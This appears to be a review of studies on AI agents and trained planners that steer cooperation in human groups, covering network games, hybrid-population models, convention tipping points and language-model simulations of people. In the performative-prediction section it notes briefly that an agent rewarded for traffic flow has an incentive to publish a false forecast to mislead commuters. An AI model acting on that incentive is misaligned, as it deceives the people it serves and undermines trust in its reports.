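McKee and colleagues also used groups of 16 but shortened the game to 15 rounds. Their planner saw the whole network, and players could refuse its recommendations.

The planner was a graph neural network, a program that starts with a description of each player and each link and updates each description using those next to it. It uses the updated descriptions to calculate the probability of recommending a change to each link and to predict how much reward will follow. During training, recommendations become more likely if they lead to more reward than predicted, and less likely if they lead to less.

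The planner's reward combined the players' earnings with a measure of recommendation quality. The planner trained for up to 50 million rounds on simulated players fitted to data from human games. The researchers repeated the training from 30 random starting points, got similar strategies each time, and chose one planner to test with people.

Cooperation increased only with the trained planner. Averaged over all conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start. In the final round, 77.7% cooperated with the trained planner (13 groups), 61.2% with a rule-based planner (11 groups), 57.0% when the planner recommended changes to a random 30% of pairs (13 groups), and 42.8% when nobody could change links (11 groups). The rule-based planner first separated cooperators from defectors and then linked cooperators to one another, with a few random changes added.

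### What the planner recommended

The trained planner's recommendations depended heavily on what the two players had just done:

| What the pair had just done | If they had no link, recommended making one | If they had a link, recommended cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% of the time | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

The planner was conciliatory in how it handled pairs of one cooperator and one defector. In each of the first four rounds, it sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations to link to a cooperator. By the last four rounds, it was sending 0.9 per round and cutting more of the existing links between cooperators and defectors.

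The result was a dense core in which 96.7% of players were cooperators, surrounded by less connected players, of whom 61.2% were defectors. Those defectors had few neighbours, nearly all of whom were cooperators. This structure may avoid the problem that made the connecting bots fail. If a cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours gains one defector as a neighbour, 91% of their neighbours are still cooperators, whereas the share would drop to 67% for a cooperator who started with two cooperating neighbours.

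"Encouraging" describes only part of this strategy. McKee and colleagues report how many pairs of each type the planner faced, so we can estimate how many recommendations it made. Across the 13 groups, it recommended adding about 1,500 links between a cooperator and a defector, but cutting about 2,600 such links and about 500 links between two defectors. Two-thirds of its recommendations involving a defector were to cut a link.

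### Testing the explanation

A neural network can succeed for reasons its designers don't understand, so McKee and colleagues tested their explanation by writing a simple copy of the strategy that used only the two players' last choices and the round number. For example, the chance that it would recommend cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the copy worked about as well as the neural network.

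The researchers also tested whether the planner had succeeded simply by creating many links. One new planner created about as many links as the original but ignored players' choices, and cooperation fell (12 groups). Another created as many links as it could, and cooperation fell even faster (13 groups). This fits the incentives, because in a fully linked group of 16, each player saves 0.75 a round by defecting.

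These follow-ups are unusually good evidence because the researchers tested their explanation on new people instead of only inspecting the program. They show that the simple rule is sufficient and that its success didn't come from the number of links. The rule linked cooperators together, broke up pairs of defectors and gave defectors some cooperative neighbours. No condition removed one of these parts while keeping the others, so the follow-ups don't show which part matters. Giving defectors cooperative neighbours early on may be essential, or it may add little.

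A newer simulation study, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), also trains a graph-network planner and then reduces its strategy to readable rules. That planner divides a shared resource instead of changing links, so the study doesn't settle whether to separate defectors or connect them with cooperators.

### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

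Much of the disagreement comes from comparing strategies that have the same name but work differently. The connecting bots never offered to cut a link, while the trained planner did so constantly. McKee and colleagues modelled the separation rule, which the planner beat, on the earlier study, but it did not try to break up pairs of defectors. The successful bots in that study offered everyone, including defectors, a chance to leave a defector. The rule's 61.2% is therefore not a failed replication of the bots' 79.4%, and neither study compared the trained planner with the most successful bots.

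The studies differed in several other ways that could have affected the results. No experiment has isolated any of these differences, so what follows is partly conjecture.

The trained planner connected defectors early and protected cooperators later. The single bot worked in roughly the opposite order, leaving defectors first and making most of its introductions later. Both raised cooperation, so no single order is likely to always be right.

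**Number of offers.** The number of offers can't be the main explanation, though it might affect which strategy works best. By the same estimate as above, the trained planner recommended changes to about 35 pairs a round, compared with about 22 offers a round in the bot study. But the random planner recommended changes to 36 pairs, and cooperation still fell. In the bot study, the connecting and cutting bots added the same number of offers and got opposite results.

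The games also differed in length, with 30 rounds in the bot study and 15 in the planner study. Defectors under the trained planner earned at least as much as cooperators on average, and more players might have noticed this in a longer game. But length does not explain why the connecting bots failed, because cooperation in their groups fell quickly.

The simple copy did as well as the planner without using the overall pattern of links. A local bot could apply the same rule to its neighbours' links if it knew the latest choices of the players involved. However, the copy could still recommend a change to any pair of players, as the planner could. Giving the rule to local bots would show whether that reach matters.

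The bot study had only eight groups per condition, so chance could have affected the size of its results. The groups with offers to cut started at 60.4%, below the experiment's average of 68.2%, so part of their 19-point rise may be a return to the average. Measured from the average start, the rise would be 11 points. But chance is a poor explanation for the final gap between 79.4% and 31.7%.

The result for random offers is less certain. Cooperation held steady when about 16% of pairs could change their link each round, but it declined at 30% both in Shirado and colleagues' experiment and under the random planner. The cooperating bots may have helped, or the result in these eight groups may have been due to chance.

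A defector whom everyone else had dropped still had the bot as a neighbour, and the bot always cooperated. The separating bots may have accidentally created a tiny version of the cooperative neighbourhoods that the trained planner gave to defectors. The single bot is evidence against this, because cooperation rose even though it abandoned defectors.

In both studies, most people cooperated in the first round, so there was already cooperation to protect. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) simulated pairs of learning programs that could break off contact with each other. When both programs learned from scratch, cooperation did not emerge. When one program always cooperated, the other learned to cooperate too, but only if they could change their link in every round. If people behave similarly, separation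 would do little in a group that consists mostly of defectors. Connecting defectors with cooperators would also be difficult there, because there would be too few cooperators.

### Why cooperate when defecting pays more?

The usual argument for separation is that isolated defectors earn less and so have a reason to change. This fits the cutting bots but not the trained planner. Under the planner, the average defector never earned less than the average cooperator. For example, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.40 a round, while a cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, earns 0.30.

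McKee and colleagues suggest that people also care about fairness and want to behave like those around them. But *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that in groups where links could change, selfishness spread from neighbour to neighbour, while people were largely insensitive to their neighbours' cooperation. This gives a reason to doubt that connecting free-riders with cooperators is enough to make them cooperate. The paper's hypothesis is that people in these groups cooperate to attract new partners, even when many of their current neighbours defect.

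That motive could help explain the planner's success, since cooperators ended up with about six more links than defectors under the planner. If the defector in the example starts cooperating, their earnings fall from 0.40 to 0.20 a round. But if cooperating eventually brings them ten neighbours who all cooperate, they will earn 0.50 a round. Cooperating can therefore earn a player more in the long run, even though defecting earns more in any given round. This explanation is also a conjecture, because the experiment did not measure what players expected.

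The planner's preference for encouragement isn't evidence that people respond better to it than to threats. Its simulated players reacted to their current neighbours and could not anticipate losing links later. Training therefore could not teach the planner to deter defection by threatening isolation, even if such threats would have worked on real people.

### Which defectors are worth connecting?

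Some defectors are closer to cooperating than others, so treating them all alike may be a mistake. In data from 1,462 people who had played a similar game for ten rounds, Zhu found that defectors who took longer to choose were more likely to cooperate in the next round. Taking about 2.7 times as long was associated with 44% higher odds of cooperating, probably because slow players were more torn. An agent could connect hesitant defectors to cooperators while helping cooperators leave quick, committed defectors.

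The idea is promising, but Zhu found a correlation in old data and did not test an agent that acts on it. Slow defectors were also slightly less likely than fast ones to accept a link to a cooperator (83.7% against 90.1%), so the people most worth connecting may be somewhat harder to connect. The signal would also be easy to fake. If players learned that hesitating brought them more cooperators to exploit, committed defectors could wait a few seconds before clicking.

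## How many steering agents does a group need, and can there be too many?

The number needed depends mainly on what the agents do. A few were enough in the successful human experiments, where three bots among twenty nodes broke deadlocks and a single bot among sixteen people changed who was linked to whom. A mathematical model published in March 2026 suggests that agents that only reward cooperation must be far more common, often a third of the group or more. In the same model, adding agents beyond a certain point makes cooperation decline again.

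### A model of people who copy successful neighbours

Fu and colleagues model a network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Some nodes, chosen at random, hold agents that follow a fixed rule. The others hold simulated people, who either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. The model uses these quantities:

- k is the number of neighbours each member has
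- c is what a cooperator pays for each neighbour, and b is what that neighbour receives
- p is the share of nodes that hold agents
- αC is what a cooperator earns from each neighbouring agent, and αD is what a defector earns from one
- β is the strength of selection, meaning how much earnings affect whom people copy
- λ is the share of people who cooperate, averaged over a very long time

This is a donation game. In the network experiments in the previous section, c/b was 1/2.

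The model has two main kinds of agent. A tit-for-tat-like agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so a cooperator earns b − c from it and a defector earns nothing. A neutral agent neither adds to nor subtracts from its neighbours' payoffs.

At each step, one randomly chosen person copies the behaviour of one of their human neighbours. The chance of copying a particular neighbour is proportional to exp(β × that neighbour's earnings), so people tend to copy those who earn more. In the basic version, nobody copies the agents, which influence people only by affecting their earnings. Very occasionally, a person picks a behaviour at random instead of copying a neighbour.

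If earnings had no effect on copying, λ would be 1/2, so Fu and colleagues say that selection favours cooperation when λ is above 1/2.

### The minimum share of agents

In the donation game, selection favours cooperation once p exceeds:

- ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1) for tit-for-tat-like agents
- that value divided by c/b for neutral agents

With four neighbours and c/b = 1/2, the minimum share of agents is (2 − 1)/3, or one third, if they are tit-for-tat-like, and two thirds if they are neutral. A group of 16 people would need 8 tit-for-tat-like agents or 32 neutral ones.

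When b/c is greater than k, the formula gives a negative number and the minimum is zero, because cooperation needs no agents. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, tested this condition with people on fixed networks. Cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k and decayed when it was not. This is good evidence for the starting point of the formula, but it doesn't test the part that involves agents.

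The condition for tit-for-tat-like agents is easier to understand in this form:

b × (1 + (k − 1)p) > c × k

The right side is what a cooperator gives up to help all k neighbours, and the left side is roughly what it gets back because it cooperates. Agents return (k − 1)p benefits on average. The extra 1 comes from clustering, because people copy their neighbours and so cooperators tend to be next to other cooperators. In the example, clustering lowers the share p needed to make cooperating worthwhile from c/b, which is one half, to one third.

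### Why agents that do nothing can help

Neutral agents help by taking up places that people would otherwise fill. A cooperator with fewer human neighbours pays less and meets fewer defectors.

The formula for neutral agents follows from the rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours. A person's behaviour can spread only if at least one neighbour is a person who might copy it. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours is a person with probability 1 − p, so someone whose behaviour can spread has 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p) human neighbours on average. With k = 4 and two thirds of the nodes neutral, this average is 2, which equals b/c.

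Diluting a group in this way can leave people poorer. In the simulations described below, c/b was about 0.29. At that ratio, the model's formula for λ gives 42% cooperation without agents and about 56% when neutral agents make up 48% of the group, the share that maximises cooperation. But those agents also replace 48% of each person's human neighbours. If b − c is 1, average earnings fall from about 1.7 to 1.2 a round, yet an operator that measured only the cooperation rate would count this as a success.

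Tit-for-tat-like agents do much better. When they make up the best share of the group, the formula gives about 78% cooperation and average earnings of about 3.1, because people also earn from the agents. The model excludes the cost of providing the agents.

### Why more agents can mean less cooperation

In simulations by Fu and colleagues on random networks of 800 nodes with four neighbours each, cooperation peaked when agents held 40–50% of the nodes and declined beyond that. They explain that a moderate number of agents shields cooperators from defectors, but too many break up clusters of cooperators and block the routes through which defectors might come to copy cooperators.

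The formula helps to show why, because it multiplies the effect of earnings by the average of 1 − 1/m, where m is a person's number of human neighbours (leaving out people who have none). The term 1 − 1/m is 3/4 for someone with four human neighbours, who can copy whichever is doing well, but 0 for someone with only one, who copies that neighbour regardless of earnings. As agents fill the network, they still reward cooperation, but fewer people have two or more human neighbours whose earnings they can compare. The average falls from 0.75 with no agents to about 0.43 when agents hold half the nodes and 0.16 when they hold 80%.

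The 40–50% figure comes from a game in which players gave up fairly little to cooperate, so it is not a general recommendation. The table adds the best shares for the game in which they gave up more, calculated from the same formula.

| Cost divided by benefit | Kind of agent | Minimum share | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Tit-for-tat-like | 5% | about 41% |
| 0.29 | Neutral | 17% | about 48% |
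| 0.50 | Tit-for-tat-like | 33% | about 59% |
| 0.50 | Neutral | 67% | about 80% |

The best shares in the lower two rows are rough, since the formula and the simulations drift apart once agents outnumber people.

As agents fill the network, λ returns to 1/2, so a group that would have managed only 42% on its own is no worse off with a large excess of agents than with none. Having too many is a greater risk for a group that already cooperates well. If b/c is greater than k, λ is above 1/2 without any agents, and saturating the network with them would lower it.

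Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, that adding more agents can disrupt cooperation. Fu and colleagues replaced their fixed agents with ones run by large language models, which followed generous, harsh or always-cooperating policies, and again found both a minimum and a best number of agents. The people in those tests were still simulated.

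### How far does the model apply to real groups?

The model assumes that selection is weak, meaning that earnings barely affect whom people copy. In the simulations, the selection strength β was 0.002. A defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 40% more than a cooperator in the same position, but people were only about 0.3% more likely to copy the defector. If the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b rises to 0.5 and β stays the same, the formula gives a negative cooperation rate for a group without agents, which is impossible. The thresholds are therefore reliable only when selection is very weak.

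Real people may respond much more strongly to money, and this can change which agents are effective. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models a game between proposers and receivers. AI receivers consistently moved people in both roles towards fairness. AI proposers influenced only human proposers, if anyone, and had no effect under strong selection, when people respond strongly to payoffs.

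Each simulation also ran for 4 billion steps, which gave every simulated person millions of chances to change, whereas the human network games lasted 15 or 30 rounds. A share of agents that favours cooperation in the long run may have little effect before a real group breaks up.

The simulated people also copy higher earners without looking ahead. Real people might respond faster because they could work out that an agent rewards cooperation, but they could also resent the agents or leave, which the simulated people can't do. The estimate of how many agents are needed is probably too high because the agents were placed randomly, and a designer could put them where they matter most. Guo and colleagues found that agents at hubs had more influence.

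A tit-for-tat-like agent must treat each neighbour separately, which is a practical difficulty. The rules of the network experiments didn't allow players to do this, but the restriction didn't affect Shirado and Christakis's tit-for-tat bots because each had only one neighbour.

### Why did the human experiments need so few?

In Shirado and Christakis's networks with tit-for-tat bots, half the nodes were bots, but they made up only 18% of each person's neighbours (one in about 5.4). The share of neighbours is the fairer comparison with the model, because the model's agents have as many links as people do. With 5.4 neighbours and c/b = 1/2, the formula gives a minimum share of 39% for tit-for-tat-like agents.

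The tit-for-tat bots' failure in that experiment is therefore unsurprising. A person with 4.4 human neighbours gives up about 22 cents a round by cooperating with them. Cooperating with the bot costs another 5 cents and brings back 10 in the next round, which reduces the loss to about 17 cents, so defecting still pays better.

This agreement only weakly supports the model. When a group falls short of the minimum, λ stays below 1/2, but the agents can still have an effect. Tit-for-tat-like agents should slow the decline at least a little, yet cooperation fell almost as fast with these bots as without any. With eight groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

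The bots that succeeded helped people change their links, which the model doesn't allow because its network is fixed. In the model, an agent can influence only its own neighbours' earnings, and only while it remains their neighbour. A bot that helps someone drop a defector changes that person's situation for as long as the link stays broken. The bot can then move on to help someone else, so one mobile agent can do work that would otherwise take several stationary ones.

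This gives designers of such systems a strong reason to consider links before rewards. With the payoffs in the example, an online community of a million people would need about 500,000 tit-for-tat-like agents for the agents to make up one third of the total. Running that many would be expensive, and their presence would substantially change the community.

People may also behave differently when a group has many agents. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. They suggest that a human majority may have prevented this in their own groups, where the AI label made no clear difference. If so, having too many agents could also reduce cooperation by changing what people believe about the group.

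### Do always-cooperating agents set a good example?

Hintze and Adami (2024) found that when agents tried to lead by example, cooperating without using rewards, they had no effect on the simulated people around them. The study, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, was published in npj Complexity.

The simulated people played a common-pot game in groups of five. Each contributed one unit or nothing, and the pot was multiplied by r. Each of the 1,024 players had their own probability of cooperating. Players who earned more left more successors, who inherited that probability apart from occasional random changes. Agents took the places of some group members, and the simulations ran for 10,000 generations.

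When the agents always cooperated, total cooperation rose only because the agents were cooperating. The number of agents did not change the value of r at which the players began to cooperate. Each agent's payment gives everyone in the group r/5, whether they cooperate or defect, so defectors keep the same advantage.

Letting each player control the agents around them worked no better. The players set the agents to cooperate but kept defecting themselves. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* says this policy "backfired", which is too strong, because the threshold for players to cooperate was the same as without agents.

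Only agents that copied the player's own behaviour changed what the players did. Let n be the size of the group and ρ the share of the other members who are agents. Cooperating pays when:

r × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ≥ n

In a group of five with no agents, r must be at least 5. If a quarter of the other members are copying agents, an r of 2.5 is enough.

This condition has the same form as Fu and colleagues' condition for tit-for-tat-like agents, with r in place of b/c and n in place of k. The two models differ in almost everything else, including how people meet and change their behaviour, but both conditions depend on how much of the benefit comes back to people because they cooperated.

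Fu and colleagues' general formula also shows why unconditional generosity fails. For any kind of agent in the donation game, the minimum share is:

(ck − b) / ((k − 1)(αC − αD + c))

An always-cooperating agent gives b to everyone, but a cooperator gives up c in return and a defector gives up nothing. So αC − αD is −c, the denominator is zero, and no share of such agents is large enough.

Not all models agree. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in existing models, a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation. The models may disagree partly because they use different games. Guo and colleagues found that cooperative agents had limited impact in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays better. But a minority of agents produced full cooperation in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply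 to a cooperator, and in the snowdrift game, where it is the best reply to a defector. The results may also depend on whether people can copy the agents directly, which Fu and colleagues allow only in an extension of their model. Generous agents that people copy can spread cooperation without changing anyone's earnings.

The always-cooperating bots in the human experiments had no clear effect either. This supports the pessimistic view, at least for small numbers of agents in games where players gain by defecting.

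In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, a person would have lost on each token they paid in even if one bot had copied them perfectly. The bot would have raised their return per token from 0.375 to 0.75. Two bots copying the same person, among the three other members, would have raised it to 1.125, which is a gain. But a bot can copy only one person at a time, and the "matching" bot in the experiment followed the group's average, so one person's token changed its contribution by only a fraction of a token.

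### How a quarter of a group can change a convention

When group members want to match one another, a committed minority can change what everyone does. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, the software paired people at random, and both players saw the same picture of a face and gave it a name. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, according to the supplementary materials by Centola and colleagues. Players saw only their own pair's choices. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates working for the researchers all began using a different one and kept using it. Players couldn't tell who the confederates were.

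The experiment had five pairs of groups, each with one minority below 25% and one at or above it. All five smaller minorities failed, including the largest, at 21%. In their groups, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. All five larger minorities, the smallest of which was 25%, won over most of the other players. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

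A simple model explains the sharp change. Suppose players use whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 interactions. If 15% of the group uses the new name, a player has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having heard it in at least seven of those 12. At 25%, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each convert makes the new name more common, which makes the next conversion more likely. In large simulated groups, the tipping point was about 24%.

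Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their simulations, the threshold rose to about 40% when players remembered 100 interactions, and fell below 10% when players liked the new convention twice as much as the old one. The experiment is good evidence that a tipping point exists, but ten groups are too few to locate it precisely.

The threshold does not carry over to social dilemmas. Once most people use a new name, using it is in everyone's interest, so the change would last even if the confederates left. In the donation game, a player earns more by defecting no matter how many others cooperate, so people who have switched to cooperating still have a reason to switch back. Agents that make cooperation worthwhile must therefore stay and keep rewarding it.

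With conventions, the risk of having too many agents is that they could move a group to a worse one. The confederates succeeded with a name that was no better than the old one, so a large enough minority of agents could also succeed with one that was worse. This differs from the risk in Fu and colleagues' model, where a larger minority can weaken its own effect by breaking up clusters, which doesn't happen with conventions.

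## How does an agent learn how a group will respond?

The best-tested method is to record how people behave, train simulated players to imitate them, and check the simulation's predictions on new people. A steering agent needs a model of the group because it can't try every intervention on a real group, and some mistakes are hard to undo. But every model leaves something out, and even an accurate one can become wrong once the agent acts on it.

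### Equations and hand-written rules

The simplest group model is an equation for average behaviour, such as Fu and colleagues' formula for the cooperation rate. An equation is quick to solve and shows which quantities matter, but it leaves out most of the differences between people, and its answer can depend heavily on a number that nobody knows precisely. *Deep mechanism design* gives the example of income tax, where the calculated best rate ranges from about 20% to 80% depending on how strongly earnings are assumed to respond to tax.

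Researchers can instead write a rule for each simulated person and let them interact. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (Kulkarni and Brunswicker, 2024) did this with a four-player common-pot game. Three players followed a satisfaction rule, becoming more likely to repeat their last action if a round paid them at least one token and more likely to change it otherwise. The fourth was a program that learned to choose its own contributions so that the others would contribute more. Total contributions were 8–9% higher than in games with four rule-following players.

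Real people may not respond this way. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, which had almost the same incentives, a generous bot had no clear effect on how much people paid in. The program could influence the simulated players by making their cooperative rounds pay well because the researchers had written that response into the players' rule. They took the rule's settings from earlier work and checked that the simulated behaviour resembled earlier findings, but did not test the program on people. Part of the 8–9% may also be the program's own contributions.

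Larger simulations have the same weakness. *Deep mechanism design* describes the AI Economist, a planner that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy. It chose rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. An early version of that study included a test with human volunteers, with equivocal results.

### Models of what people believe and want

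Two people can behave identically for different reasons. Someone who pays nothing into a common pot may expect everyone else to pay nothing, may prefer to keep the money, or may have no money to give. News that others are contributing could change the behaviour of someone who expected them not to, but it won't change the behaviour of someone who has no money. A model of average contributions doesn't distinguish between these people.

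Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and want. In *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) propose giving AI systems a narrow form of this ability, covering people's beliefs, preferences and constraints. They cite evidence that theory of mind predicts how well human groups perform. They also describe Cicero, a program that played the strategy game Diplomacy against people. It predicted each player's moves from the state of the game and the players' messages, then planned its own moves and messages around those predictions.

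Cicero used such a model successfully, but it was built to win, not to help the group. Theory of mind may make AI systems better group members, but this is still a hypothesis.

Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour. If everyone in a group cooperates, for example, an agent can't tell from the records who would exploit the others given a safe chance. *Deep mechanism design* notes that this is a problem for methods that estimate what people want and then assume they will pursue it, because people rarely enter the situations that would reveal their preferences.

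### People simulated by language models

Researchers can also describe a person and a situation to a language model and ask what that person would do. This requires no records of the group, so it is tempting to use for interventions that nobody has tried. Tests against real experiments suggest that these simulations can help predict the direction of an effect, but do not reliably predict its size or who will respond.

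*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to steering a group. The researchers recreated an experiment on foreign-policy decisions in which 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader discussed a choice. In the simulation, each member was a copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a profile drawn from the original survey. In one task, both real and simulated groups took more risks when the choice was described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved.

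The real and simulated effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them.

The simulation did not predict who would respond most. Using the experiments on individuals, Zhu and colleagues ran 108 checks of whether an effect depended on a personal characteristic. The human data showed six such patterns and the simulated data showed eleven, but none matched. A steering agent that used the simulation to decide whom to approach would have been misled.

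Realistic answers are not good evidence that a simulation predicts effects correctly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a test of 11 climate messages. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as predictions from simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the error of the regressions. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases.

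The errors were largest for behaviour. Among real people, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action on it (0.11), while among simulated people the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. An agent relying on such simulations might therefore change what people say and wrongly expect their actions to follow.

Training a language model on data from the actual population is of limited help in predicting how that population will respond. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with verified vaccinations in two field trials, in Ghana and Sweden. In the part of the Swedish data held out from training, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

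The researchers then trained the models on a fifth of each trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates became much more accurate, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced the chance results of that small sample. In the Swedish sample, the payment had a 1.6-point effect, and models trained only on that sample predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across all the interventions, the models' errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of a forecast of zero effect.

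These three studies mainly used models that newer models have since surpassed, so the best current models may do better. For now, it makes sense to use models to screen a long list of ideas, then test the promising ones on people.

### A planner trained on virtual players

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest example of a group model that worked on people. Four players shared a pool that started with 200 units. In each round, a planner divided the pool among them, and each player chose how much of their share to return, keeping the rest as earnings. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200 units. If the pool ran out, nobody could earn any more.

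The players could keep about 29% of their shares every round without shrinking the pool. Suppose each receives 50 units and returns 35.7. Together they return 142.9, which grows back to 200. If one player keeps all 50, that player gains an extra 35.7 units, but the pool grows back only to 150, and an equal split in the next round gives everyone 37.5.

Koster and colleagues built and tested the planner in stages:

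1. They recorded 537 games in which people played under hand-written rules, random divisions or an early version of the planner.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people. Each virtual player saw the current offers, everyone's previous choices and the size of the pool, and had a memory of earlier rounds.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train a planner on the virtual players, rewarding it for the players' total earnings over 40 rounds.
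4. They tested the planner on new groups of people.

McKee and colleagues also trained their network planner on simulated players. Other researchers have trained planners to win players' votes rather than to raise their earnings.

At the second stage, the researchers kept four networks that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under random divisions. This choice may have made the virtual players unrealistic by favouring those that respond well to a sensible planner, so the tests on people are essential.

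The first test compared the planner with three simple rules, using 40 groups for each. The equal rule gave everyone the same share. The proportional rule divided the pool according to what players had returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule averaged the two. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone earns the same to close to 1 when one person earns nearly everything.

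| How the pool was divided | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active | Inequality of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Total earnings under the planner were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mainly because there was little to divide. The planner was only slightly better than the mixed rule at keeping everyone in the game.

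The proportional rule failed because a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return. The planner also cut off players who kept everything, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer that let them start again. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was full, and when the pool was low it favoured players who returned more.

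### The simple rule that players preferred

Koster and colleagues turned this strategy into a formula. If R is the size of the pool, the rule divides a share w = (R/200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. Because the exponent is so high, the division depends mostly on what players returned until the pool is nearly full. With 200 units the rule divides everything equally, with 190 it divides about 32% equally, and with 180 only about 10%.

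In a second experiment, again with 40 groups for each method, the formula and the planner both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule. Earnings did not differ significantly between the formula and the planner, but the formula produced less inequality. The virtual players had predicted this result even though their training included no games with the formula, which is good evidence that they had learned more than a few memorised situations.

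The researchers then trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games in which people played with the planner or the formula. They trained a second planner on these players and compared it with the formula, using 80 groups for each. The new planner produced higher earnings, but also more inequality.

Players nevertheless preferred the formula. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again. But the researchers explained to players how the formula worked and told them only the planner's goal, so the preference may reflect the explanation, the greater equality, or both. The planner would be hard to explain equally well, so its opacity is also a real disadvantage.

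The work is limited because its players came only from the UK and the USA and could not talk to one another or organise themselves. In simulations with virtual players, games under the first planner could last 271 rounds on average, but people never played beyond about 40, so that figure remains a guess.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* extends the idea to networks with many overlapping pools. It replaces the human records with a fixed rule in which people tend to copy higher earners. In simulation, the planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, compared with about 50% under proportional division. This shows what would work if people followed that rule, which is much weaker evidence than a test on real people.

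### Why a correct model can become wrong

A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts, because people respond to the forecast or to decisions based on it. A steering agent's predictions are usually performative, since the agent makes them to guide its actions.

Suppose 700 of a city's 1,000 commuters take the bridge and the rest take the tunnel. An app starts publishing a forecast of bridge traffic, and some people switch to avoid the crowd. The number who take the bridge becomes 900 minus half the forecast.

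1. The app publishes 700, which was correct until now. The number taking the bridge falls to 550, so the forecast is 150 too high.
2. The app learns from the new data and publishes 550. Some commuters return and 625 take the bridge, so the forecast is 75 too low.

The error halves each time, and the forecast settles at 600, which remains correct after publication. But retraining would fail if commuters reacted three times as strongly, so that the number on the bridge was 1,500 minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 700 would then bring 450 people, and a forecast of 450 would bring 825, so the error would grow with each retraining.

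A stable forecast may not produce the best result either. If traffic flowed best with 500 people on the bridge, the app in the original example could achieve this by publishing a false forecast of 800. An agent rewarded for traffic flow rather than accuracy therefore has a reason to mislead people.

Training data shows how people behaved under old policies, but the agent needs to know how they will behave under a new one. *Deep mechanism design* calls this a paradox, because a good planner needs a good model of people, but the data for that model can come only from people who have interacted with the planner. A model that imitates past behavior can also miss sudden changes in the whole group. For example, few people buy a telephone when hardly anyone else has one, so early sales records would reveal little about how quickly sales could rise later.

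Repeated testing and retraining helps, as with Koster and colleagues' second planner. Another remedy is to train the planner more slowly than the simulated players, so that the players adapt to each version of the policy before the planner changes it. The planner then learns from the behaviour its policy eventually produces, not just from the players' first reactions.

A planner's model of a group doesn't always get worse as the group gains experience with the planner. In a final experiment, Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three games in a row, half with the second planner and half with the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. The greater danger may be that people who know the planner is learning from them could behave badly during data collection to get a more generous policy later.

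### Steering while still learning

Sometimes an agent has no records of a group and no chance to start again. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* studies a mediator, an outside agent that adds payments to a game to guide how the players learn. The mediator must work out how the players learn and steer them to a better outcome in a single run.

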